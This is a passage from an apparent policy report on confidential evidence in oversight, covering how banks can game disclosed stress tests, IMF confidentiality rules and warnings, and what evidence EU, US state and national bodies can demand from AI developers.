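The two European samples overlap. The EBA's test covered banks with 75% of the EU's banking assets (EBA, 2025), and the ECB tested 51 large and 45 medium-sized banks in the euro area (Finadium, *ECB stress test shows banks face €628bn losses from severe shock*, 2025). The larger falls in capital in Europe do not show that European banks are weaker, because the scenarios and methods differ. The EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025) reports that capital fell by less than in the 2023 test, although the scenario was about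 as severe, and attributes the smaller fall to the banks' strong income.

Every American bank stayed above the minimum capital ratio. First Citizens, which bought much of the failed Silicon Valley Bank, ended lowest, with its ratio falling from 11.2% to 6.7%. The average fall was slightly smaller than the 1.8 percentage points of 2025, but the 2025 test covered only 22 banks. The Federal Reserve also admitted that the 2025 figure partly reflected unintended volatility in its models, according to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025).

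An American bank's result normally helps set its capital requirement for the following year. In February 2026, however, the Federal Reserve decided to leave these requirements unchanged until 2027 while it considers public comments on its models. For this year at least, the published figures do not directly affect how much capital a bank must hold.

Regulators in both the EU and the US publish stress-test results for individual banks. The EBA's *2025 EU-wide Stress Test* (2025) lists each bank's capital ratios in its annexes, and the agency planned to release further data on more than 120 banks in December 2025, according to GRC Report's *EU Banks Show Resilience in EBA's 2025 Stress Test* (2025). The Federal Reserve publishes a page on each bank with its capital ratios, its losses on seven types of loan, its trading losses and its income. It publishes quarterly projections only for all the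 banks combined.

The page for Ally, which was called GMAC until 2010, shows its CET1 ratio falling from 10.2% to 7.8% in the test. The bank earns $7.7 billion before losses, but sets aside $10.1 billion for bad loans and has some smaller losses, which leaves a pre-tax loss of $3.1 billion. That loss equals 2.0% of its risk-weighted assets, so it explains most of the 2.4-point fall. The page does not itemise the rest, such as tax and payments on preferred shares.

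The Federal Reserve projects that Ally will lose 7.0% on a category of loans that includes car loans, compared with an average of 7.3% across all 32 banks. More than half of Ally's loan losses come from this category. Ally's page does not explain why its rate is slightly below average, and a reader who wanted to dispute the figure would need to know how the model works.

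## Should banks know how they will be tested?

A stress test involves two secrets, the bank's data and the examiner's method. The data, such as Ally's records of its car loans, remain confidential. The method consists of the scenario and the models that estimate the resulting losses. For years the Federal Reserve kept much of its method secret too, because a bank that knows the test in detail can prepare for the test instead of a recession. Banking groups sued over the secrecy in December 2024. The Federal Reserve published its models the following October, and in September 2026 it committed to inviting public comment every year.

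Publishing the method helps banks more than it helps outsiders. Ally can put its own loans into the equations and estimate its result in advance. An academic can look for mistakes in the equations, but cannot run them on Ally's loans.

### What banks knew before 2025

The Federal Reserve always disclosed part of its method. Until 2018 it described the models in an appendix to the results. From 2019 it also listed the main variables in each model and, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), showed how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks still could not reproduce the calculation.

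Banks received each year's scenario by 15 February. By then they could no longer change most of what the Federal Reserve would test, because the test used their balance sheets from 31 December.

The method became more important in 2020, when the Federal Reserve introduced the stress capital buffer. This capital requirement equals the fall in a bank's CET1 ratio in the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If Bank S, the invented bank whose ratio fell from 12% to 8.9%, plans to pay $0.4 billion in dividends, its buffer is about 3.6%, or $2.9 billion. Every $100 million that it can remove from its projected after-tax losses reduces the capital it needs by the same amount, until the buffer reaches the minimum.

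### How could a bank beat a known test?

The simplest way for a bank to exploit a published model is to buy assets whose losses the model underestimates. Suppose the model applies a loss rate of 6% to all commercial property loans. Bank S knows from its own records that it would lose about 4% on warehouse loans and 9% on hotel loans, and hotel loans pay more interest. If it moves $10 billion from warehouse loans to hotel loans, the model's projected loss stays at $600 million, but the loss the bank should expect rises from $400 million to $900 million.

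Other banks can read the same model and may buy hotel loans too. A fall in tourism would then hurt all of them at once. The Federal Reserve calls this danger "model monoculture", meaning that banks come to rely on one model and miss the same risks. Banks may also spend less on their own models, which might have revealed the problem.

A bank can also buy protection that works only in the test. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led the Silicon Valley Bank review, described how some banks bought short-term "macro hedges" in the late 2010s. These contracts would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, but they reduced some banks' projected losses in the test by billions of dollars. The banks would have had to keep renewing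 them in a real downturn, at prices they could hardly afford.

Supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges. Barr's own account of the episode doesn't entirely support his case for secrecy, because the models were still largely secret at the time. Banks only needed to guess that the next scenario would be another deep recession.

There is little firm evidence on how much banks would adapt to a fully public test. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve's proposal to disclose its testing method, conceded that disclosure could make it easier for banks to game the test. It cited several studies, including one by Cornett and colleagues on how banks behave around the Fed's tests. But the proposal did not estimate how much gaming would reduce banks' capital, an objection Barr raised in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance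 the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025).

The G-SIB score is a useful comparison because its formula is public. Behn and his colleagues found that banks cut their balance sheets at year-end, which shows that banks respond to a known formula. But shrinking a balance sheet for a few days is different from filling it with riskier loans.

Barr's other precedent is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies that the government took over in September 2008. He said their supervisor's test had become formulaic and missed the growing danger. Their failure shows how much harm an outdated test can do, though a supervisor can also let a secret model go out of date.

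### When secrecy makes banks too cautious

Even if secrecy prevents gaming, a bank that cannot predict the test may avoid useful lending. Yaron Leitner, whose work on publishing results appeared in the previous section, modeled this trade-off with Basil Williams. The following example illustrates their model with invented numbers.

A bank can buy government bonds or lend the money to firms building factories. The loans would earn it $10 million more than the bonds. But the bank does not know how the supervisor's model treats such loans, and thinks there is a 40% chance that they would make it fail the test. Failing would cost it $30 million, so the expected cost of making the loans is $12 million. The bank buys the bonds, even if the loans are sound.

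The supervisor has three options:

- **Keep the model secret and leave the test alone.** The bank does not game the test, but nobody builds the factories.
- **Publish the model.** If the factory loans pass, the bank makes them. It may also make bad loans that the model wrongly passes.
- **Keep the model secret and make the test easier.** If the chance of failing drops to 20%, the expected cost is $6 million and the bank lends. But an easier test also lets through more banks that are short of capital.

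Leitner and Williams show in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that the third option can solve the problem of excessive caution. But they find that some disclosure may be better if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. Secrecy probably deters banks with a high appetite for risk less because they will take risks even if the test is secret. Gaming the test also does less harm when shortfalls are less costly, which would explain the second condition.

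An earlier version, Leitner and Williams (2017), found that secrecy is not the best policy if the supervisor is too uncertain about the banks' characteristics. Such a supervisor would struggle to judge how easy to make the test.

In the model, the case for secrecy is therefore strongest when shortfalls are expensive, banks are fairly cautious and the supervisor knows them well. Full disclosure makes most sense when gaming would do little damage. Shortfalls at the largest banks can be extremely expensive, as they were in 2008, and that is a reason to keep at least part of the test secret. But nobody has measured the other conditions well enough to say how much of it should be secret.

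### What did the banks ask the court to do?

On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups sued the Federal Reserve in a federal court in Ohio. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. The groups argued that the Act required the Fed to do the same for its stress-test models and scenarios, because these helped to set each bank's capital requirement. Van Voris and Levitt report in *Bank groups sue Fed over stress tests, seeking transparency* that the groups asked the court to declare the models and scenarios for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 tests unlawful.

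The groups did not ask the court to abolish the test. In passages of the complaint that American Banker quoted, they supported both the buffer and using test results to set it. Banks clearly hoped for lower requirements, but their case was reasonable in principle, since a firm that must raise billions of dollars because of a calculation would normally expect to see it.

Disclosure can also expose errors. Goldman Sachs appealed against its 6.4% capital buffer in 2024, and the Federal Reserve lowered it to 6.2%. The Federal Reserve later cited coverage of the appeal as an example of feedback on its revenue model. If a bank could find a fault with only partial information, outsiders with the full equations might find more.

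The banks also complained that their capital requirements moved up and down for no clear reason. The groups said this made banks hold extra capital just in case the requirements rose unexpectedly, according to Banking Dive. Barr agrees that a more predictable test would lead banks to hold less capital above the minimum, but he regards the extra capital, which the banks would like to lend, as protection in a crisis.

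### From a secret model to an annual consultation

The Federal Reserve had announced its plan to change the test one day before the banks sued. Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, complained that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

| Date | What the Federal Reserve did |
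|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | Announced that it would seek comment on its models and scenarios |
| April 2025 | Proposed averaging each bank's results over two years |
| 24 October 2025 | Published its models and proposed an annual comment process |
| 4 February 2026 | Froze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027 |
| 30 September 2026 | Adopted final rules on disclosure and averaging |

The October documents described the equations, coefficients, assumptions and known weaknesses of 21 component models. The Federal Reserve said it published them mainly to become more accountable, get suggestions for better models, help banks plan their capital and help investors judge a bank's risks. It concluded that these benefits justified disclosure despite the drawbacks.

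Barr voted against the freeze that the Federal Reserve (2026) announced in February. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), he called the existing buffers outdated and wanted new ones that reflected each bank's current risks.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board approved the final rules by six votes to one. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the rules would improve accountability and reduce volatility. Under the first rule, it will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. Under the second, it will average each bank's two most recent stress test results, starting in 2028.

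The Federal Reserve estimates that, together, the rules should cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report. Averaging two years of results could alone explain a reduction of that size. If a bank's result jumps from 3% to 5% and stays there, its averaged requirement rises to 4% in the first year and 5% in the second. The Federal Reserve could have averaged results without publishing any equations, so the drop in volatility is a weak argument for disclosure.

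### Can a supervisor publish the questions and still surprise banks?

To limit gaming, the Federal Reserve proposed in 2025 to test banks on their balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December. It could then publish the scenario for comment after the September date, when it would be too late for banks to rearrange their loans in response. However, the figures would be three months older by the time of the results.

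For banks with large trading businesses, the proposal extended the window in which the Federal Reserve can set its test date from five months to a full year. A bank trying to look safe on the test date would have to keep up that appearance for much longer. The final rule also applies two market shocks a year to these banks and counts the larger loss, which should make the test harder to hedge against.

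These protections work better against temporary tricks than lasting ones. A surprise date can catch a bank that sells risky assets for a week, but not one that holds hotel loans all year because the model underestimates their risk. To address lasting tricks, the Federal Reserve has to improve the model, and under the new rules it must consult the public before making a material change.

### Why did Barr vote against the rules?

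Barr expects the consultation to weaken the test even if everybody tells the truth. Suppose a model overstates losses on credit cards by $2 billion and understates losses on hotel loans by $2 billion, so the total is right. Banks will object to the first error and have no reason to mention the second. If the Federal Reserve corrects only the errors banks report, the total becomes $2 billion too low. Academics and consumer groups could point out the second error, but they have less data and less money at stake.

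He also argued that the October proposal was already making the test easier. Even without any gaming by banks, the new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' capital ratios after stress by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, equal to roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected a new revenue model to offset most of that increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last because the model relied partly on the industry's own estimates. When the Board adopted the final rules, it asked for more comments on how to model banks' income other than interest, so part of the offset may still change.

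Barr also objects to the time and staff the new process requires. Each year, the Federal Reserve has to publish scenarios, answer comments and run the test, which could slow its response to a new danger. It also cannot take back a published model. If banks game the test more than expected, the details will remain useful to them until the models change substantially.

Supporters see the predictability as an improvement. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association said public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Senator Elizabeth Warren opposed the averaging proposal in 2025, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," according to Banking Dive.

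Barr's alternative was to stop using the test to set capital requirements. In his view, this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models, so supervisors could change them freely and test banks against several kinds of crisis. Most banks other than G-SIBs would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%, while banks with large trading businesses would need more. The Bank Policy Institute rejected the idea as poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

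A fixed buffer would also ignore some real differences between banks. Bank S would need $0.9 billion less capital than it does now, although the test found it riskier than many others. Barr would let the Board order an exceptional bank to hold more. But that bank would probably demand to see how the Board had calculated the extra amount, which would restart part of the argument over secrecy.

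## How does the IMF judge a country's banks from data it cannot publish?

National supervisors publish stress-test results for named banks, but the IMF normally cannot name them. It supervises no banks, so it uses confidential data from a country's own authorities to test the banks, then reports results for "Bank A" and "Bank B" or for all the banks together. The country can usually stop the IMF from publishing even these results. The IMF and the FSB also brief ministers and central bank governors twice a year on severe but unlikely dangers, but do not publish a report on the briefings.

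### Which countries must take part?

The IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. IMF staff work alone in advanced economies and with the World Bank elsewhere. The program had assessed 157 members by 2021, according to the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review*. The IMF was then doing 12 to 14 assessments a year, which took up about 3% of its direct spending.

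The IMF's stability assessments were voluntary at first. In 2010 its Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, made them compulsory for the 25 jurisdictions that mattered most to global financial stability. The Board raised the number to 29 in 2013 and 47 in 2021. Most of the 47 are due for an assessment every five years and the rest every ten. Any other country can ask for one.

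The 2025 programme included China, India and Switzerland on the five-year cycle, Slovakia on the ten-year cycle, and four volunteers, including Azerbaijan and Moldova, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*. Assessments can run late, as India's did when eight years passed after its previous one in 2017. The IMF cannot fine a country for being late, but it publishes a list of members whose regular economic reviews or compulsory stability assessments are more than 18 months overdue (IMF, 2026).

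A country does not have to give the IMF data on individual banks, even when an assessment is compulsory. Under the IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026), members have no duty to provide information so detailed that it discloses the affairs of individuals or corporations. Many provide it anyway, but they can decide how much to share and on what terms.

### From a questionnaire to the Executive Board

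The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, a guide for national authorities, describes most of the procedure:

1. The team settles with the authorities what to cover. A few staff may visit for three or four days.
2. At least two months before the main visit, the team sends questionnaires. These ask for data on individual institutions for the stress tests, and the answers are due a month before the visit.
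3. The team spends about two weeks in the country, or makes two such visits if it is the first assessment. The IMF usually sends a mission chief and at least four or five others. They meet officials, banks and trade associations, but do not ask the banks for business secrets.
4. The team leaves the authorities an aide-mémoire, a confidential summary of its findings and recommendations. The authorities can point out factual errors.
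5. The team writes the main report, the Financial System Stability Assessment, for the Executive Board. The authorities do not see a draft.
6. The IMF publishes the main report if the country consents. Technical notes on particular subjects may follow.

The confidential material commonly includes each bank's balance sheet, liquidity figures and supervisory data, and sometimes a sample of examination reports. Only the team may use it. Other IMF staff and the Executive Board do not receive it, so the directors discuss the team's conclusions about a country's banks without seeing the figures behind them. This protects the banks' data from officials of other governments, but it also prevents the Board from checking the team's work.

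If a country asks, the team will give it a formal letter promising secrecy or sign a confidentiality protocol. The World Bank has its own disclosure policy, so a country that hosts a joint team has to consult it separately.

IMF staff must keep confidential information secret whether or not they have signed anything for the country concerned. Unlike a national supervisor, the IMF also has a protection against court orders, because its founding treaty makes its archives inviolable. The IMF applies this even to subpoenas.

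### How close does the team get to the data?

The team's access depends on the country's secrecy laws and how much its officials trust the IMF. Four arrangements are common, and a single assessment can combine them.

| Arrangement | What the team can do | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The team holds data on named banks and runs its own model | Change the assumptions, rerun the test and compare each bank's data with its accounts | That the bank told its supervisor the truth |
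| The team works with the data on the authority's premises | Much the same, but only while it is there | That the authority has made all the relevant files available |
| The team receives data without the banks' names | Run its own model and find weak banks | That the data match the banks' accounts, which it cannot easily look up |
| The authority or the banks run the test | Set the scenario and question the results | The data, the model and the arithmetic |

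A test run by people further from the bank can be at least as accurate as the bank's own, because the bank has a reason to choose mild assumptions. The bank can use its records on every loan, though, while an IMF team with two weeks in the country may have only totals by type of loan.

Suppose Bank C has €5 billion of capital and €40 billion of loans. The team's scenario implies a 5% loss on loans of this type, or €2 billion, so the bank survives. But €8 billion of the loans went to companies in one property group. If the group fails and repays only half, the bank loses €4 billion on those loans and €1.6 billion on the rest, which is more than its capital. The team could find this risk from a list of the largest borrowers and their owners, but with only the totals it would report that Bank C had passed.

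Readers can learn much about the arrangement used from the stress testing matrix that an IMF assessment usually contains. This table lists who ran each test, which institutions it covered, and the source and date of the data. It helps to read the table before the conclusions, because a finding that the banks are resilient is weaker evidence if the banks did the calculation themselves.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019) that the IMF still had limited access to the information it needed. In its discussion of country assessments, the office added that national authorities have data they cannot legally share with the IMF. In 2021, the IMF's Board was still calling for efforts to ease data constraints.

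### What did readers learn about eight banks in Azerbaijan?

Azerbaijan's latest assessment shows how much the public can learn from results that don't name the banks. In the severe scenario, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 4.5 percentage points. Eight of the 23 banks, with 35% of the system's assets, could fall below the minimum, and their combined capital shortfall would be about 0.5% of GDP. These figures come from *МВФ рекомендует Азербайджану усилить финнадзор и повысить независимость Центробанка*, a story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

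A reader can calculate that the eight weak banks have on average 4.4% of the system's assets each, and the other fifteen 4.3%, so the weak banks are not especially small on average. But the eight could be one large bank and seven tiny ones, which would be a very different problem for the government. The central bank can look up which banks are weak and act, while a depositor knows only that about a third of the country's banks might fall short in a severe crisis.

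The IMF reached a more reassuring conclusion about Portugal, which had a compulsory assessment. Its main report, *Portugal* (2026), dated 15 May and published in late June, described the risks as moderate. According to Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), a news agency report, the IMF found that the banks could withstand shocks about as large as those of the European debt crisis, but it wanted the authorities to watch house prices closely. The IMF's *Technical Note on Systemic Risk Analysis* (2026) for Portugal followed on 27 July. It covers the tests of solvency and liquidity, weaknesses in particular sectors and the links between institutions. Readers therefore could not examine the method until about a month after newspapers had reported the conclusion.

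### What can a government have deleted?

IMF staff may not negotiate the main report with the country. Afterwards, the government can ask only for corrections, a few additions to its own stated views, and the deletion of two kinds of information that are not already public. The first is information that is specific enough, and matters soon enough, to create a clear risk of a disruptive market reaction. The second is operational detail about a policy that early disclosure would seriously undermine. The passages below are invented.

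| Passage in the report | Can the government have it deleted? |
|---|---|
| The central bank will close two savings banks on the first weekend of March | Yes, if publishing the date would wreck the plan |
| The deposit insurance fund has money for only one more failure, and a bank is about to fail | Probably, because it is specific and could start a run |
| The banks would need more capital in a severe recession | Normally no, because the IMF seldom treats its staff's analysis as specific enough |
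| The finance minister puts pressure on the supervisor | No, because political embarrassment is not a ground for deletion |

The report should not contain confidential data on individual banks. If it includes any by mistake, the IMF's management can approve removing the data before publication.

The Executive Board always sees the deleted passages. A government must normally ask for changes within a week of the Board's discussion, and the IMF will not consider requests after 28 days. If the deletions would undermine the credibility of the whole assessment, the Managing Director has to recommend that the IMF not publish it. This should prevent a government from getting a misleadingly favorable assessment published under the IMF's name.

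The technical notes contain much of the detail on the stress tests, but they have weaker protection. They fall outside the transparency policy, and the authorities may see them in draft. Under the guidance, staff should limit changes and must include a general warning that specific information may have been deleted, so readers cannot tell from the warning whether anything is missing.

The IMF (2024) reported that most of its Executive Directors, who represent member governments, wanted more flexibility to modify documents before publication. Staff had consulted them for the 2024 review of the IMF's transparency policy. Some Directors also suspected that the IMF applied the rules unevenly. The IMF acknowledged this concern, as well as long delays in publishing some country papers. The Board now receives a yearly report on every request for a change, with the reasons for approving or rejecting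 it. The public sees only the totals, so outsiders cannot check whether large countries get more deletions than small ones.

### What if the country says no?

Since a 2009 review of its rules, the IMF has been able to publish the main report unless the country objects, asks for more time or insists on agreeing what to delete before the Board finishes its discussion. A country that asks for more time gets 14 days, and can then extend this to 28. Since a 2024 reform, the IMF can also publish if the country has not responded by the end of that time. A country can opt out of this system, and the IMF then needs its explicit agreement to publish.

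If the country refuses, the IMF does not publish the main report. It can still announce on its website, without the country's consent, that the country has declined. The notice stays up until the report is published. The country can agree to publication later, but if the report is more than 90 days old by then, the IMF publishes it without publicity so that readers don't mistake it for a new one.

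Publishing the technical notes requires the agreement of both the country and the IMF's management. Neither side may publish the aide-mémoire, even if both want to.

The IMF has one way to override a country's refusal. If conditions in the country tend directly to produce what the IMF's treaty calls a serious disequilibrium, members with 70% of the votes can approve publication of the IMF's views. The IMF has never tried to use this power. Members would have to vote to expose another member, probably during a crisis, and might set a precedent that could be used against them the next time they were in trouble.

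The IEO found that about two thirds of the main reports completed since 2010 were public. The share was 85% for the 29 jurisdictions then on the compulsory list and 55% for other countries. The 2024 reform may have raised these figures. But if governments are more likely to withhold unfavourable reports, the published ones make the world's banks look healthier than they are, and outsiders cannot estimate by how much.

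### How good did the evaluators think the assessments were?

The IEO judged that the FSAP had provided high-quality, in-depth assessments of the 29 jurisdictions, and that the IMF had substantially improved its financial sector work since the 2008 crisis, but it called the progress uneven. The IMF had given priority to the compulsory assessments and reduced its coverage of other countries. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the world economy with limited staff, but it leaves smaller countries with less outside scrutiny, even though their supervisors may need it more.

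Many national authorities thought their own experts were at least as good as the IMF's. These experts spent far more time on their country's banks than a visiting team could, and they had better data. An outside team can still be useful because it can criticise the supervisor more freely than the supervisor's own staff can. In surveys for the IMF's 2021 review, national authorities praised the clarity and candour of its recommendations.

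Those surveys are weak evidence of candour, though. Respondents had read the confidential aide-mémoire, while the public sees only the documents the IMF publishes. Respondents also reported carrying out most of the recommendations, and blamed political obstacles for many of those they had not. The IMF's later reviews of a country are supposed to check such claims, but its advice is not binding.

The IMF is reviewing the programme again. In UA.News' *IMF updates financial sector assessment program to account for AI risks*, which summarises a Bangkok Post story, Michaela Erbenova of the IMF describes plans to examine more closely whether financial systems could keep running through a cyberattack. The review will also consider whether national authorities have the rules and qualified staff to deal with banks' use of AI.

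### Did the assessments warn of earlier crises?

The IMF's record before the 2008 financial crisis was poor. In 2006, IMF staff updated their assessment of Ireland and found that the main banks had enough capital to withstand a range of shocks. Two years later, after a property crash much worse than the shocks tested, the government had to guarantee the banks' debts. In the summer of 2008, IMF staff finished an update on Iceland. The banks reported more capital than the rules required, and the stress tests suggested that the system was resilient. All three large banks failed that October.

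Iceland is the more troubling case because even access to every return that the supervisor had would not have revealed the problem. The banks had inflated their reported capital by lending money to buy their own shares, and a stress test that starts with overstated capital also ends with overstated capital. To find the fault, the team would have had to go through loan files, which a handful of visitors cannot do in two weeks.

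The United States, where the crisis began, had never had an assessment. It had declined to volunteer while the programme was optional, and the IMF did not complete its first US assessment until 2010. China's first came in 2011. The Irish and Icelandic reports suggest that a team sent to Washington in 2006 might well have missed the danger, but it would at least have asked American officials who was watching firms such as AIG. This gap in coverage helped persuade the Executive Board to make assessments compulsory in 2010.

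A later case, Moldova, is harder to judge from outside. The IMF's *Republic of Moldova* (2026) notes that the country had both an FSAP and a banking crisis in 2014. The order of events that year does not show whether the FSAP team foresaw trouble, and the team's frankest advice would have been in the aide-mémoire, which is still secret.

In 2019 the IEO cautioned that a major crisis had not yet tested the IMF's reforms. The collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023 was a partial test. It came between Switzerland's 2019 assessment and its next one in 2025. An assessment every five years can find a weak law or an understaffed supervisor, but it is far too infrequent to catch a bank that is losing its depositors. The IMF depends on its regular reviews of each economy for that, which are usually yearly and cover banks in less depth.

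### The warnings that only officials hear

In 2008 the G20 asked the IMF and the body that became the FSB to work together to spot extreme dangers to the world economy. The result was the Early Warning Exercise. It deals with tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great damage, according to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023). The two bodies present their findings twice a year, at the IMF's spring and annual meetings, to a committee of finance ministers and central bank governors.

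The method combines statistics with judgment. In an early description of the approach, the IMF (2009) argued that models alone would not be enough and that staff should also consult widely. The IMF (2010) then published a guide to the exercise, which covers advanced and emerging economies and draws on analytical techniques, practical experience, judgment and special databases. According to the guide, the exercise is meant to help prevent crises and limit the damage, not to predict when they will happen.

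John Lipsky, then the IMF's second-in-command, wrote in *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) that focusing on underlying weaknesses should let governments act earlier and plan better for emergencies. The IMF discusses findings about a particular country with that country, and the gist may appear in the documents for the country's regular review. So some of the content reaches the public, but readers would have trouble telling which parts came from the exercise.

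The case for secrecy is stronger for the Early Warning Exercise than for an FSAP. Publishing a warning to ministers that a large government might default within two years could frighten lenders and bring the default closer. The IMF recognises this danger in its general rules on deletions. Staff projections are seldom sensitive enough to delete, but in rare cases the IMF has removed parts of very pessimistic scenarios, and the Early Warning Exercise consists of such scenarios. Officials may also speak more freely about each other's economies in private. The ESRB keeps some of its warnings secret too, but it publishes others.

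The publication rules for country reports do not apply to the briefings. A background paper to the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) lists statements to committees of the Board of Governors, the IMF's highest body, among the documents outside the policy. The committee that hears the warnings is one of those committees, so the briefings are not subject to any deadline or presumption of publication.

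Evaluators disagree about how useful the exercise has been. Bessma Momani and four co-authors argued in *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* (2013) that it had not realised its full potential, partly because the IMF and the FSB had not made the most of working together. Six years later the IEO found that it was "increasingly respected" as a source of insight into the global financial system. The exercise may have improved in between. But officials could respect the exercise without acting on its warnings, and neither finding identifies a government that changed a policy because of one.

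Even with full access, it would be hard to judge how accurate the warnings are. Suppose the exercise presents ten unrelated dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening within a year. If those estimates are exactly right, there is about a 60% chance that none happens. Ministers who heard ten warnings and saw none come true that year might conclude that the staff were raising false alarms. Over ten years and 100 such warnings, about five should come true. Anyone with the complete list could check whether the actual number was closer to five or to thirty, and which disasters were missing from the list.

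Outsiders do not have the list of what worried IMF staff. The IMF already opens many of its Board papers to the public after three, five or twenty years. It could do the same with the old briefings, since a list of the staff's concerns from 2012 would be unlikely to cause a bank run today.

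## What confidential evidence do AI assessors get today?

The European Commission can now order AI developers to hand over documents and open their models for testing, and can fine them if they refuse. In the United States and Britain, most outsiders still need a developer's permission to see its unpublished evidence. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let small teams of evaluators work inside their companies, with access that few governments have. None of these arrangements gives the UN panel or the *International AI Safety Report* a right to the evidence, so both depend on what others decide to publish.

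### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

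A formal request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A provider that ignores it or gives misleading answers risks a fine. If the documents do not show whether the provider has complied, the Office can ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. Independent experts may do this work on the Office's behalf, according to the text of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm.

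The Office sent its first requests to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The certification firm Nemko Digital points out that these were requests for information, not a public disclosure of findings. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the Office asked, but not what the companies answered.

The European Commission still regards informal talks with providers as its first tool for checking compliance, and it may lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

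The Act's secrecy article requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone who works for them to protect trade secrets and source code. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Bank supervisors use MoUs in much the same way. The clause mentions only regulators, so it would not cover a scientific body such as the UN panel.

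The EU has its own scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to a model they suspect poses a concrete risk in the EU. The panel cannot demand documents from developers itself. Like the ESRB, it has to persuade a more powerful body, in this case the Commission, by showing that its work requires them. This still gives the panel a legal path to developers' files, which neither of the international assessments has.

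### What will American states collect?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers. Most of the duties below apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for audits |
| Non-public evidence | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Reports of safety incidents | Evidence that the developer has complied with the law |
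| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An independent auditor that the developer hires |
| What the public gets | A yearly anonymised summary of incidents, from 2027 | A yearly report from the office | A summary of each audit |

A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through the state's public records law. State officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The reporting law does not mention foreign or international bodies.

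Under the California and New York laws, developers write reports about themselves, and neither state sends in resident examiners. Illinois will add an outside check. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, endorsed the Illinois bill and argues that a credible audit needs deep access to non-public information. AVERI also notes that signatories to the EU's code of practice must already give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time.

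Investigators can sometimes get more evidence than any of these laws provides. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of the industry, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal emails, and some may become public in court. But a case may take years, and it is meant to decide whether the company broke the law, a narrower question than how dangerous its models are.

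### Who tests models before release?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release if the developer agrees, but it has no legal power to require developers to take part. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary agreements with major developers and focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

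The two institutes have sometimes worked together. In late 2024 they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published summaries. The British institute also published results for five models that year, using colours in place of the models' names, much as the IMF writes about "Bank A".

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order's conditions include confidentiality, protection against insiders, and limits on use and disclosure (NTD, *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order*, 2026). Developers can also help the government choose "trusted partners" that will get early access. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, will administer classified benchmarks. Because the benchmarks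 are classified, the public may not learn the questions or the scores.

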